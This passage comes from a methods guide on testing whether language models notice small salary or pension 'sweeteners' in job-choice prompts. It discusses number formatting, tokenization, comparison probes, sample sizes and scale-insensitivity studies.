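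The factors ranged from 0.54 for Pythia to 1.33 for a small Llama 3.2 model, far below 10. But in Llama 3.1 8B, this direction didn't reliably put the numbers in the right order. When the researchers chose the direction that best predicted the numbers' values, the factors were higher, and Mistral's was about 15, with a wide margin of error. The amount of compression therefore depends partly on the method.

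They also ran the analysis on strings of random letters of the same lengths as the numbers. A single direction captured 31% to 60% of the variation for numbers but only 16% to 24% for letters, so length alone is unlikely to explain the number line.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that a logarithmic scale fitted the models' internal representations of magnitude better than a linear one in all 96 combinations of model, subject matter and layer. The scales for durations and distances were logarithmic too, yet the models performed no better than chance when comparing these quantities, so an orderly internal scale does not guarantee that a model will use it when it chooses.

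If ratios matter to a model, a £500 raise on a £42,000 salary is a weak signal. The same £500 would stand out much more if it raised an annual bonus from £1,000 to £1,500.

#### An extra digit adds a jump

Cacioli's controls tie the jump at 10 and 100, described in the previous section, to the number of digits. Cacioli found no jump around 15 and only a slight one around 150. There was also no jump between cold and hot temperatures, where the words change but the number of digits does not.

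The jump also affected the models' answers. Four of the six models identified the larger of two numbers correctly at least 99.9% of the time. But for the same ratio between the numbers, the gap between their scores for the two answers was 0.23 to 0.47 standard deviations wider, depending on the model, when the numbers were on opposite sides of a digit boundary. An extra digit might therefore strengthen a model's preference for a raise even if the model always identifies the higher salary correctly.

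### Rules for writing the sweetener

No study has tested the rules below in a sweetening test. They are inferences from the experiments above and from ordinary test design, and each has a drawback.

Offers A, A+ and B should all have salaries with the same number of digits, so that no comparison crosses a boundary such as £100,000. This keeps the groups of digits aligned under every scheme and avoids the jump that Cacioli found. But it also rules out some natural amounts and limits how large a raise can be. A tester who increases the raise step by step to measure the width of a preference gap may have to start from a lower salary.

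Both figures should have the same number of decimal places. For example, the pension contributions should be 9.80% and 9.11%, rather than 9.8% and 9.11%. A model that read the digits after the point as whole numbers would then compare 80 with 11 and still get the order right. But the test would no longer show how the model handles 9.8%, which is how many people would write the figure. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves on real job advertisements should include the unequal format as a separate condition.

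**Separators and units should be the same throughout.** Both salaries should have commas, a pound sign and the words "a year", and the prompt should say whether they are before or after tax. Comparing a monthly salary with an annual one adds a calculation to the test. The addition experiments indirectly support using commas, but German and several other languages use the comma as a decimal point, so a translated prompt needs the local format.

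Plain characters are the safest choice for writing the sweetener. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, then changed the formatting of simple questions that the models could mostly answer. Putting technical content into LaTeX, a typesetting language, reduced accuracy by an average of 22% of its original level, and decorative Unicode characters reduced it by 53%. These models had about a billion parameters, but much larger commercial-scale models were only modestly more robust.

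Using several starting salaries varies how many digits change while keeping the raise the same. A raise from £42,000 to £42,500 changes one digit, while one from £41,800 to £42,300 changes two. If changing two digits shifts choices more, the model is responding to more than the money. The drawbacks are that each pair gets fewer runs, the salaries look less round, and a change in the thousands digit may make a raise seem bigger than it is.

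**The raise can be attached to a smaller amount.** For example, both employers could pay a £1,000 annual bonus, which the hospital then increases to £1,500. The applicant still gains £500, but the figure rises by 50% instead of 1.2%. This should make the raise easier to notice if the model represents amounts by their ratios. But the large percentage might also lead a model to overvalue the increase, which can settle a choice that would have stayed open with a modest sweetener.

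**The prompt can state the difference in words**, for example by saying that the hospital pays "£42,500, which is £500 more than the museum". The model then doesn't have to compare the salaries itself. The unsweetened prompt needs a matching phrase, such as "£42,000, which is the same as the museum", or the wording will change along with the salary. However, stating the difference draws attention to money and may reveal the purpose of the test. A model might choose the hospital because the prompt stresses its higher salary, even if it would have ignored the £500 in an ordinary description.

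The tester could instead mention that the hospital has just raised its offer from £42,000. The model could then compare the old and new offers, which it otherwise can't do when they appear in separate conversations. This works even when the museum offers no salary. But the model may take a recent raise as a sign that the hospital is struggling to recruit, which could make the job less attractive.

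**The sweetener can be written without numerals.** For example, the hospital could add free lunches on working days. The model then has no amount to misread, and the tester can still check that it prefers the job with lunches to the same job without them. To keep the descriptions equally long, the unsweetened version might say that staff can buy lunch in the canteen.

A free lunch has no stated value, however, so the tester can't increase it by known steps or compare it directly with a £500 raise. Its appeal may also depend on the job, since it is worth more to someone with fixed hours on one site than to someone who travels. Ordered verbal descriptions, which a later section discusses as value ladders, partly solve the problem of unknown size.

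The raise from £42,000 to £42,500, written with commas and with the museum job starting at the same salary, follows most of these rules and would suit a first test. Running the lunch version alongside it would help show whether a null result is specific to numbers. If free lunches change the model's choice and the raise doesn't, the model may have misread the raise or given it little weight. A preference gap could still explain the result if the model values the lunches at more than £500.

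### The rewriting control

A rewriting control changes how an amount is written but not its value. The tester might write 9.8% as 9.80%, or £42,500 as £42500 or "forty-two thousand five hundred pounds". A model that responds only to the value should make the same choice each time.

Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, points out that standard tokenizers split 0.1, 0.10 and 0.100 into different token sequences, so a model has to learn that they are equal. Chetverina proposes a tokenizer that would give all three the same tokens, but has not yet tested it in a trained model.

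In the pension version of the job offers, both employers start at 9.11% and the hospital then raises its contribution. The tester writes the raised figure as 9.8% in one version of the prompt and 9.80% in another, and compares both with the original prompt. The table shows how to interpret the main outcomes, assuming enough runs to distinguish a real shift from chance.

| Shift with 9.8% | Shift with 9.80% | Likely explanation |
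|---|---|---|
| None | Towards the hospital | The format 9.8% hid or weakened the raise |
| Towards the museum | Towards the hospital | The model read 9.8% as less than 9.11% |
| Towards the hospital | Towards the hospital, by a similar amount | The raise has an effect that does not depend on this detail of spelling |
| None | None | A preference gap, no weight on the pension, or a reading error in both formats |

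In the first two cases, the tester should not report a preference gap from the 9.8% result, because the control has shown that the choice depends on something other than the size of the contribution.

An unchanged choice is less informative, because a model will pass the control if it ignores pensions or makes the same mistake with every format. The control can reveal only errors that depend on how the number is written. Checking that the model reads the amount correctly requires a numeracy probe.

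Different ways of rewriting the salary test for different problems. Removing the comma from £42,500 leaves the digit tokens unchanged in a model that gives each digit its own token. In a model that groups digits in threes from the left, it changes 42 and 500 into 425 and 00. If the choice changes only in models that group digits this way, the grouping is a plausible cause, although the models will differ in other ways too. Writing the salary in words removes the digits, but it looks odd in a job advertisement and makes the prompt longer.

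Rewriting an amount may also change what it conveys. Chetverina notes that trailing zeros can matter in financial and scientific records, where they indicate precision. A bare "£42500" might look careless and make the employer seem less professional. The tester can reduce this problem by rewriting the amounts in both offers. A change that involves no number also helps, such as swapping "irregular hours" and "some travel" in the museum's description. If the swap affects the choice as much as the rewritten salary does, the model is probably sensitive to wording in general.

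The control adds runs to the test. Comparing 9.8% with 9.80% takes two prompts, and detecting a difference of 0.20 between them takes about 98 runs of each, as in the previous section. Removing commas also changes the unsweetened prompt, so the tester has to measure the effect of the raise in both formats and compare the two effects. Detecting a difference of 0.20 between those effects takes about 196 runs of each of the four prompts, or about 784 in total, four times as many as the original test needs to detect a shift of that size.

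## Testing whether the model can tell which amount is larger

The simplest numeracy probe is a comparison probe, in which the model must name the larger of two amounts, such as the higher of the two salaries.

Most recent models would pass an easy version of this test. The errors researchers still find involve very long numbers, mixed notations or units, and particular prompt formats, so a test that avoids all of these may miss an error that affects the preference test.

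### How well recent models compare numbers

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models from 2025. They considered comparing two numbers too easy for these models, so they mostly used longer lists of up to five numbers. The models had to pick the largest or smallest number, sort the list, or say which of several intervals a number belonged to. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and in many lists they began with the same digits.

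Each model answered 500 questions of each type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, including the lowest score on each task.

| Model | Reasoning | Largest or smallest | Sorting | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 99.4 | 95.6 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | None | 99.8 | 99.6 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Maximal | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | None | 95.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
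| GPT-5 | Minimal | 98.8 | 98.4 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 100 | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Surprisingly, DeepSeek v3.1 without reasoning chose the wrong interval in nearly a fifth of the questions, even though it sorted almost every list correctly. It could evidently tell which numbers were larger, since sorting a list takes several comparisons. But the interval questions described each interval with inequality signs and asked for a letter, so the model also had to match the correct ordering to the right one.

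The researchers didn't test which feature of the question caused the errors. But a forced choice between two jobs also requires the model to answer with a letter, so a tester can't assume that a model that sorts numbers well will name the right letter when asked which job pays more.

Every model that offered maximal reasoning scored at least 99.8% on intervals when using it. Maximal reasoning took much more text, with DeepSeek v3.1 writing an average of 1,490 tokens per interval question, compared with 7 when reasoning was off. The researchers told all the models not to use calculators or code, but they could not check whether the commercial ones used them anyway, so they treat those scores as upper bounds.

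In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. For each type of task, Ni recorded the longest numbers each model could handle with at least 90% accuracy. Claude could compare much longer decimals than the other two, while GPT-5.4 remained strong on whole numbers. Ni attributes these differences to the models' tokenizers, but the models differ in many other ways that the test did not control for. A five-digit salary is a short number, so these limits matter mainly to testers who use huge sums or rates with many decimal places.

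Models that did well on isolated numbers also did not always do well on numbers in longer material. On a set of isolated tasks with shorter numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 76.6%. On one set of questions about lists of numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude only 33.9%. Two job descriptions differ from a list of numbers, but these results are another reason to run the probe with the full descriptions.

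Reasoning didn't always help either. Raising Gemini 3's reasoning from minimal to high increased its accuracy on the longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0% but lowered it on the shorter ones from 92.5% to 86.4%. These totals cover comparison, arithmetic and other tasks, so they don't show that reasoning makes comparisons worse. Ni's paper is a survey that gives few details of its own experiments, so its figures deserve less weight than those of Kreitner and colleagues.

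Developers have since released stronger models, which may make fewer mistakes. But even a perfect score on 500 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%, and a preference test may use only one pair of salaries. A high average score doesn't show whether the model reads that pair correctly in that prompt, which is what the tester needs to know.

### Amounts in different notations

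Some errors appear only when two numbers are written in different notations. Yuchi and colleagues found that language models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, but were much less accurate when the notations were mixed, as in 580 against 5.7 × 10². They tested nine models on 1,600 of these mixed pairs.

The middle column below gives the accuracy of the models' own answers, where guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple predictor that the researchers trained on each open model's internal activity.

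| Model | Model's answers correct | Predictor correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |

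The experiment shows that a model can compare numbers perfectly in one notation but poorly across two, so the probe has to use the same notations as the preference test. Employers rarely advertise salaries in scientific notation, but one might write "£42.5k" where another writes "£42,000", and the experiment didn't cover such abbreviations.

The models had most trouble with numbers of similar size. Up to five worked examples raised their overall accuracy, but when two numbers differed by less than about 7%, the smaller models still performed at around chance and the two GPT-4.1 models got only 75% to 85% right. The hospital's 1.2% raise is well within that range. A tester who used mixed notation and tested the model with widely spaced salaries would therefore overestimate how well it reads the raise.

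The worked examples also help explain why Llama-2 and Mistral kept naming the second number. Each prompt in the main experiment contained one example. When the researchers swapped its two numbers, Llama-2 switched to naming the first. It had been copying the position of the example's correct answer, regardless of the values. Alternating the positions over several examples removed the bias in Llama-2 and Mistral but not in one of the DeepSeek models. A comparison probe should therefore contain a worked example only if the preference test has one.

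### What internal activity can show

If the predictors were so accurate, a tester with access to an open model might be tempted to study its internal activity instead of asking it questions. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Yuchi and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of each question, which can be written as h, and searched for a set of weights w and a constant b such that

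w · h + b > 0

whenever the first number was larger. The expression w · h means multiplying each entry of h by its weight and adding up the results. They fitted the weights on 8,000 pairs and tested them on the separate 1,600. Researchers call this kind of predictor a linear probe, although, unlike a numeracy probe, it doesn't ask the model anything.

The separate size estimates described earlier came from the hidden state at the end of each number, and they could not order two numbers within about 15% of each other. The predictors that used the hidden state at the end of the question generally did better on close pairs, and much better for four of the seven open models. Those models held information about which number was larger, but the separate estimates were too rough to reveal it.

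A noisy linear predictor is weak evidence that the model itself can't distinguish two amounts, because the predictor can miss information that the model has. A single weighted sum may fail if the model stores the sizes of prices, dates and measurements in different ways, which the researchers suggest as one reason their estimates were worse on scientific papers. The predictors also transferred poorly between notations. One that worked almost perfectly on ordinary decimals explained only 56% of the variation when the researchers applied it to scientific notation, and the reverse transfer explained 34%.

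An accurate predictor doesn't show that the model uses the information either. A predictor using Llama-2's hidden states identified the larger number 98.4% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guesses. Training the seven open models on the comparison task closed much of this gap, raising the average accuracy of their answers from 57.3% to 91.6%. It reached 94.8% when the training also pushed the hidden states to separate the two cases more clearly. But a tester wants to know how a model reads amounts as it stands, not after further training.

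#### Salaries in separate prompts

The contrast between the two kinds of predictor also shows a limit of comparison probes. If the museum offers a flat instead of a salary, the model never sees the two hospital salaries together. It could score 100% on the direct comparison, perhaps by noticing that the third digits differ, and still treat the two salaries as equally good when it sees them separately.

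Asking the model to repeat the hospital's salary in each conversation would not help much, because a model that copies the digits correctly may still give both figures the same weight.

One untested option is to show the model each salary in a separate conversation and ask it to rate how well the hospital job pays, from 0 to 1,000. If the average rating is reliably higher for £42,500, the model can distinguish the two salaries even when it sees them separately. Equal ratings would be weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may round both ratings to 600 while the difference in salary still affects its choice.

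### Amounts in different units

Employers also state pay over different periods, so each number comes with a unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The questions covered lengths and masses in metric and imperial units.

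They measured how close each comparison was with the following margin, where r₁ and r₂ are the two numerals and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive, and the second is larger if it is negative. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The researchers sorted 5,000 comparisons into 18 groups by margin. Accuracy was high when the margin was large in either direction and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. All seven models showed this pattern, and comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be the hardest.

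The errors were systematic. For metric lengths, the researchers tried to predict how strongly a small Qwen3 model favoured one answer over the other. In close comparisons, where the larger length was less than about 1.6 times the smaller, the true margin between the lengths explained only 2.2% of the variation in the model's preference. Two crude cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76.3%.

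To check that these cues affected the answers, the researchers found the parts of the model's hidden state that carried the two cues and replaced them with the same parts from other questions. The answers tended to change in the direction the new cues predicted. Replacing the parts that represented the two full lengths on a common scale had less effect. The researchers don't claim to have found the model's complete method, but exact conversion of the units is a poor description of its behaviour on close comparisons.

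The job offers could create the same conflict. Suppose the museum pays £42,000 a year and the hospital advertises £3,541.67 a month, or £42,500 a year. The museum's offer has the larger numeral, but the hospital's has the larger unit, since a pound a month is twelve pounds a year. The totals are also nearly equal, which is where the models made most of their errors. The experiments didn't include money, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over, but a model that relied on the numerals would treat the raise as a large pay cut.

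If both salaries are annual, the unit doesn't bias the model toward either job, and the larger number is the higher salary. This supports the earlier advice to keep units the same. A tester who wants to include realistic advertisements with mixed pay periods should run the comparison probe on those same advertisements.

The models also tended to be more accurate when the question came before the two quantities rather than after them, when it asked for the larger quantity rather than the smaller, and when units were spelled out rather than abbreviated. None of these differences held in every setting. Job descriptions usually come before the question, which was the harder order here, so the probe should keep that order.

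The main experiments used short answers without written reasoning. In sample outputs from a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the model often converted the units step by step, sometimes in both directions. Sasaki and colleagues noted that it could still fall back on a rough judgement when one quantity was clearly much larger, which is usually good enough in such cases.

### The case of 9.8 and 9.11

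The pension version of the job offers could trigger the best-known error of this kind, because some language models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The two numbers have the same notation and unit, so a difference in notation or unit can't explain the mistake.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which of the two numbers was bigger in three prompt formats. The model was never wrong in a plain format that ended with "Answer:", always wrong in a format that labelled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:", and wrong 95% of the time in its official chat format, which puts special markers around the user's message.

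The numerals and their tokens were identical in all three formats. If the tokens alone had caused the mistake, the model would have made it in all three. They may still contribute, but only in combination with the surrounding text.

Sandoval then looked for where in the model the format began to matter. Language models pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. When Sandoval copied the attention patterns at layer 10 of 32 from a prompt that worked into one that failed, the model answered correctly, and copying them in the other direction produced the error. The format had evidently changed how the model processed the same digits.

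Parts of the paper warrant caution. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always gives its top-scoring answer, so the runs repeat one test and provide little evidence about other prompts. An error rate of 95% is also puzzling, because one would expect either 0% or 100% at that setting. An appendix contradicts the main text by presenting the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works. It also lists error rates such as 25% and 95% for models that Sandoval says he ran ten times each, although ten runs can produce only multiples of 10%.

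These problems make it unwise to conclude that any particular format is safe, or to accept the paper's broader claim that even-numbered attention heads specialise in comparing numbers. The more modest finding is that changing a prompt's format can reverse a model's answer to the same question.

Sandoval also tried four other pairs of decimals:

| Pair | Plain format | "Q:" and "A:" format |
|---|---|---|
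| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong |

These results don't fit the simple explanation that the model compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. If it did, it would also have put 8.12 above 8.7, 7.85 above 7.9 and 3.25 above 3.4, but it got all three pairs right. Both of its errors involved a number ending in .11, which could be a coincidence with so few pairs. A tester who finds that the model compares 8.7 and 8.12 correctly therefore can't assume it will do the same for pension rates of 9.8% and 9.11%.

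### Designing the comparison probe

The probe should differ from the preference test only in its question. The tester keeps both job descriptions, with their duties, hours and travel, and replaces "Which job would you choose?" with "Which job pays the higher salary?" The model still answers A or B. The amounts, number format, system instructions, chat format, reasoning mode and sampling settings stay the same.

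The two questions should go in separate conversations. A model that has just answered a question about pay may give the salary more weight when it chooses a job, and one that has just chosen the hospital may try to defend its choice.

#### Orders and employers

The tester should ask the question in both orders and also give the raise to the museum in half of the prompts. If the raise always went to the job the model likes better, the model could answer every prompt correctly by naming that job, without comparing the salaries. The table shows the accuracy that different answering habits would produce when the tester uses both orders equally often.

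| How the model answers | Hospital pays more | Museum pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the salaries correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Always names the job listed second | 50% | 50% |
| Always names the hospital | 100% | 0% |
| Always takes the higher salary for the lower | 0% | 0% |

A model that always names the hospital averages 50%, as does one that always names the second job, so the tester should report each combination of order and employer separately. It also helps to include some prompts in which both jobs pay £42,000. These have no correct answer, but they show which letter the model tends to choose when the salaries don't favour either.

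A few prompts can ask which job pays less. If the model still names the better-paid job, it may be ignoring the question and picking the larger number. That would be a failure to follow instructions, and it would make the model's correct answers about which job pays more weaker evidence that it understood the question. The tester should score these prompts separately because Sasaki and colleagues found that models tend to do worse when asked for the smaller quantity.

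#### How many pairs and how many runs

Like the preference test, the probe needs different pairs of salaries, such as £41,800 and £42,300 or £43,100 and £43,600, not just many runs of one pair.

A model that gets every pair right could still have a true error rate above zero, because occasional mistakes may not show up in a short test. The table gives the highest error rate at which a perfect score would still have a 5% chance, assuming the pairs are a random sample of the salaries that interest the tester. The last column uses the earlier formula to calculate the share of the sweetener's effect that remains.

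| Different pairs, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Share of the effect that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 72% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 88% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 94% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% |

For most purposes, 100 pairs would be enough. At worst, reading errors would then reduce a shift of 0.20 to about 0.19. Testing each pair in both orders and with both employers takes 400 prompts, each with a very short answer if reasoning mode is off.

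If the preference test uses only one pair of salaries, probe results for other pairs are less useful. The tester can instead keep that pair and vary the rest of the prompt, for example by reordering the duties or rewording the hours. The preference test should include the same variations, so that the probe covers the prompts on which the conclusion rests.

Running each prompt several times is still worthwhile when the model samples its answers. At temperature 0, a model that gave the right letter a probability of 51% would score 100%, and so would one that gave it 99%. With sampling, the first model would be wrong in nearly half its runs. If the developer exposes the probabilities of the two letters, the tester can see this difference directly.

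In reasoning mode, the tester should also check how often the model's written steps in the preference test state both salaries, and whether they state them correctly. The probe asks the model to compare the salaries, so it will probably write both down and compare them. In the preference test, it may discuss the hours and the travel without mentioning pay. If it rarely states both salaries there, a perfect score on the probe doesn't show that it compared them when it chose.

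#### Reporting accuracy for each pair

High average accuracy can hide errors on the amounts used in the preference test. Suppose a probe uses 20 pairs of amounts, and the model always reads 19 correctly and always reverses the other. Its average accuracy is 95%, which suggests that reading errors would weaken the sweetener's effect by only a tenth. But if the preference test used only the reversed pair, the model would treat every raise as a cut, and the measured effect would have the wrong sign.

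Combining results is especially risky for the pension rates, where the model failed on one pair but not on a similar-looking one. The tester should report accuracy separately for 9.8% against 9.11% and for 9.80% against 9.11%, and should not combine either with the salary results.

When the model fails on a pair, the tester can rewrite the amounts and run both the probe and the preference test again, or drop the pair. The tester should set the rule for dropping pairs, such as dropping any pair with accuracy below 95%, before anyone looks at the preference results. Otherwise a tester who expects to find a preference gap could keep the unreliable pairs that seem to show one and drop those that don't.

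## Testing whether the amount moves the choice at all

A model can name the higher salary every time and still choose between two jobs as if the salaries were equal. This is called scale insensitivity, which means that valuations or choices change little or not at all when the quantity at stake changes. If a model is scale insensitive or misreads the numbers, an unchanged choice is not evidence of a preference gap.

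Recent experiments have produced conflicting results about how common the problem is. Models that barely respond to amounts in one question format respond strongly in another, and some respond to changes that should make no difference.

### Ratings and choices over the same amounts

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how they would feel about winning or losing sums from £0.20 to £12. The models answered on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), with each question in a separate prompt. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's ratings, with separate values for gains and losses:

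size of rating = β × amount^ρ

Here β is the rating for £1, and ρ determines how quickly ratings grow as the amount increases. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. If ρ is 0, every amount gets the same rating.

For the nine models trained to follow instructions, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. For the tenth, a base model given a slightly different prompt, it was about 0.07. A standard estimate for people is 0.88, although it comes from their choices rather than their ratings. On its fitted curve, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating rose only from 25 for a £1 win to about 27 for a £12 win.

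With exponents this low, a small sweetener barely changes the rating. Raising an amount by 3% multiplies the rating by 1.03^ρ, which is an increase of 0.9% if ρ is 0.3 and 0.09% if ρ is 0.03. The hospital's 1.2% raise would increase it by 0.36% or 0.04%. On a rating of 40, that is at most about 0.14 points, which would usually be lost to rounding if the model answers in whole numbers. However, the curve may not hold for salaries, because the researchers fitted it to sums of £12 or less.

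The scale may cause some of the flatness. A model that rates a £2 win 45 out of 50 has little room to rate a £12 win higher. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge this problem but did not repeat the experiment with a wider or unlimited scale.

The same models also made choices about these sums. Each prompt offered a fifty-fifty gamble or a sure outcome, such as a half chance of £10 or a guaranteed £4. The gamble in this example has the higher expected value, since it pays £5 on average. The table compares the exponents with how often each model took the gamble.

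| Model | ρ for gains | ρ for losses | Took the better gamble | Took the worse gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 97.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 96.9% | 5.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 94.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 82.9% | 53.6% |
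| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 31.9% | 22.8% |

Most of the models followed expected value closely, although their ratings hardly rose with the amount. The exponents were also a poor guide to the choices. Llama 4 Maverick's ratings of losses grew faster than any other model's, yet its choices depended least on which option was worth more. Ratings are therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a sweetener is large enough to affect a choice. But the differences in these gambles were mostly much larger than 1.2%, so the results don't show that a £500 raise would affect a choice.

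#### Judging amounts singly or together

The ratings tracked the amount of money much more closely when the model could compare sums. Marks and Vollberg tested GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 in two further conditions. When the prompt included the model's earlier questions and answers, ρ rose from 0.16–0.20 to 0.34–0.56. When the model rated all the sums in one list, ρ reached 0.87–0.98, so the ratings were almost proportional to the money. A version about stock prices produced the same pattern.

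Some of this proportionality probably came from copying the amounts. The researchers ran each condition 30 times, and in 25 of GPT-5 nano's 30 lists, every rating was the sum rounded to a whole number, such as +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. Those ratings show that the model can reproduce an amount, but they are weak evidence of how much it values the money.

Even so, the results suggest that the model is most likely to miss the sweetener when each prompt contains only one salary, as it does when the museum offers a flat instead of a salary.

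### Votes at any price

Some models ignore even large amounts. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked six models to advise a household on a vote about a policy that would improve water quality in rivers and lakes but cost the household an extra tax every year for five years. They tried ten tax amounts from $20 to $3,000 and asked about each one ten times. The models could reason before voting yes or no.

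In the first round, the household earned $75,000 a year. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 runs, even when the tax was $3,000, or 4% of the household's income. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that tax. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded clearly to the tax, and their yes votes fell to 0% and 8% at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price of improving a distant watershed, but voted yes at almost any price to improve the household's own.

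Haiku's votes may not reflect a real willingness to pay. In an earlier round, the researchers asked it for the highest tax a household with an income of $100,000 should accept, and its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. It then recommended that a poorer household pay $3,000. Its maximums were also unstable, and were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure.

The order of the answers could also explain the flat votes. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and the researchers did not test the reverse order. A habit of choosing the second option, or of agreeing, could have produced Haiku's 600 yes votes however it processed the tax. A similar habit in Sonnet 5 and Terra would mostly have raised the tax at which they switched to no, and their votes would still have changed with the tax.

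The experiment also included scope tests, which economists use to check whether people value more of a good at least as highly as less of it. In one, the policy covered either the household's local watershed or a region about 25 times as large that contained it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison the researchers could score. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the full region less than the local watershed in five of eight comparisons.

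Passing did not require a strong response to size. For one type of improvement, Sonnet 5's votes implied a willingness to pay $1,155 a year for the local watershed and $1,463 for the whole region. People in the original survey were willing to pay about $316 and $300, respectively. A weak response to size is not always a mistake, because a household may reasonably care most about the water near its home.

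### Choices that move smoothly with payoffs

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* provides the best evidence that amounts affect models' choices. Twelve models chose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk, without writing out their reasoning. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it in every pair, after a correction for the order of the options.

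The models also switched from a reference investment to an alternative as the researchers improved the alternative step by step from worse than the reference to better. A perfect score on this test only required the preference to switch somewhere along the way, so it doesn't prove that the preference changed smoothly. Stronger evidence comes from a simple formula combining return and risk, which explained 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly the seven open models favoured one option.

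The strength of the response varied greatly between models, however. According to the fitted formula, an improvement worth one percentage point of return would raise the chance of choosing the improved option from 50% to about 81% in Gemma 4 31B, but only to 51% in Llama 3.1 8B. A sweetening test of Llama with that improvement could easily detect no effect, even though the model's choices depended on the payoffs in an orderly way. Asking Llama to explain its reasoning first raised the predicted figure to about 55%.

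These investments differed by much more than the hospital's raise. Returns changed in steps of one percentage point and risk in steps of five, and in the dominance pairs one option was better on both. A model could therefore produce these results even if a small improvement in a single number didn't affect its choices.

The order of the options also mattered most when they were about equally good, as they are meant to be in a sweetening test. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted how often an open model chose the same position both times. It never did so when one option was clearly better, but it did in 14% of pairs that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of pairs that the formula rated as equally good. If the hospital and the museum are close to a tie, position could easily hide the effect of a small raise.

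### Choices that change when they should not

Amounts can also influence choices for the wrong reason. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had each of five models play ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers multiplied every penalty in the game by the same number, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000.

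Multiplying every penalty by the same number keeps their relative sizes the same, so standard game theory predicts no change in behaviour if the players care only about the penalties. But every model's behaviour changed. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points across the ten scales, while Grok 4.20's varied by 64 points, from 27% to 91%. The models' cooperation rates often moved in different directions.

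How the numbers were written explains little of this, at least for one model. When Han and colleagues added a third decimal place without changing the penalties, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation changed by about one percentage point. Raising the penalty scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost 10 points.

The researchers offer several possible explanations that their experiment can't separate. For instance, the story and the personality instructions in the prompt stayed the same while the penalties grew, so the numbers may have become more prominent relative to the text. Models may also represent fractions differently from whole numbers, or have learned from human writing that large numbers are important.

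In a sweetening test, a larger number might change the model's choice simply because it is larger, so a changed choice doesn't prove that the model valued the extra money.

### Poor numeracy or a coarse preference?

If the hospital's raise doesn't change a model's choice, the model may have failed to interpret £42,500 correctly, which would be a numeracy error. Or it may have interpreted the figure correctly but treated small differences in pay as unimportant, which would be a coarse preference.

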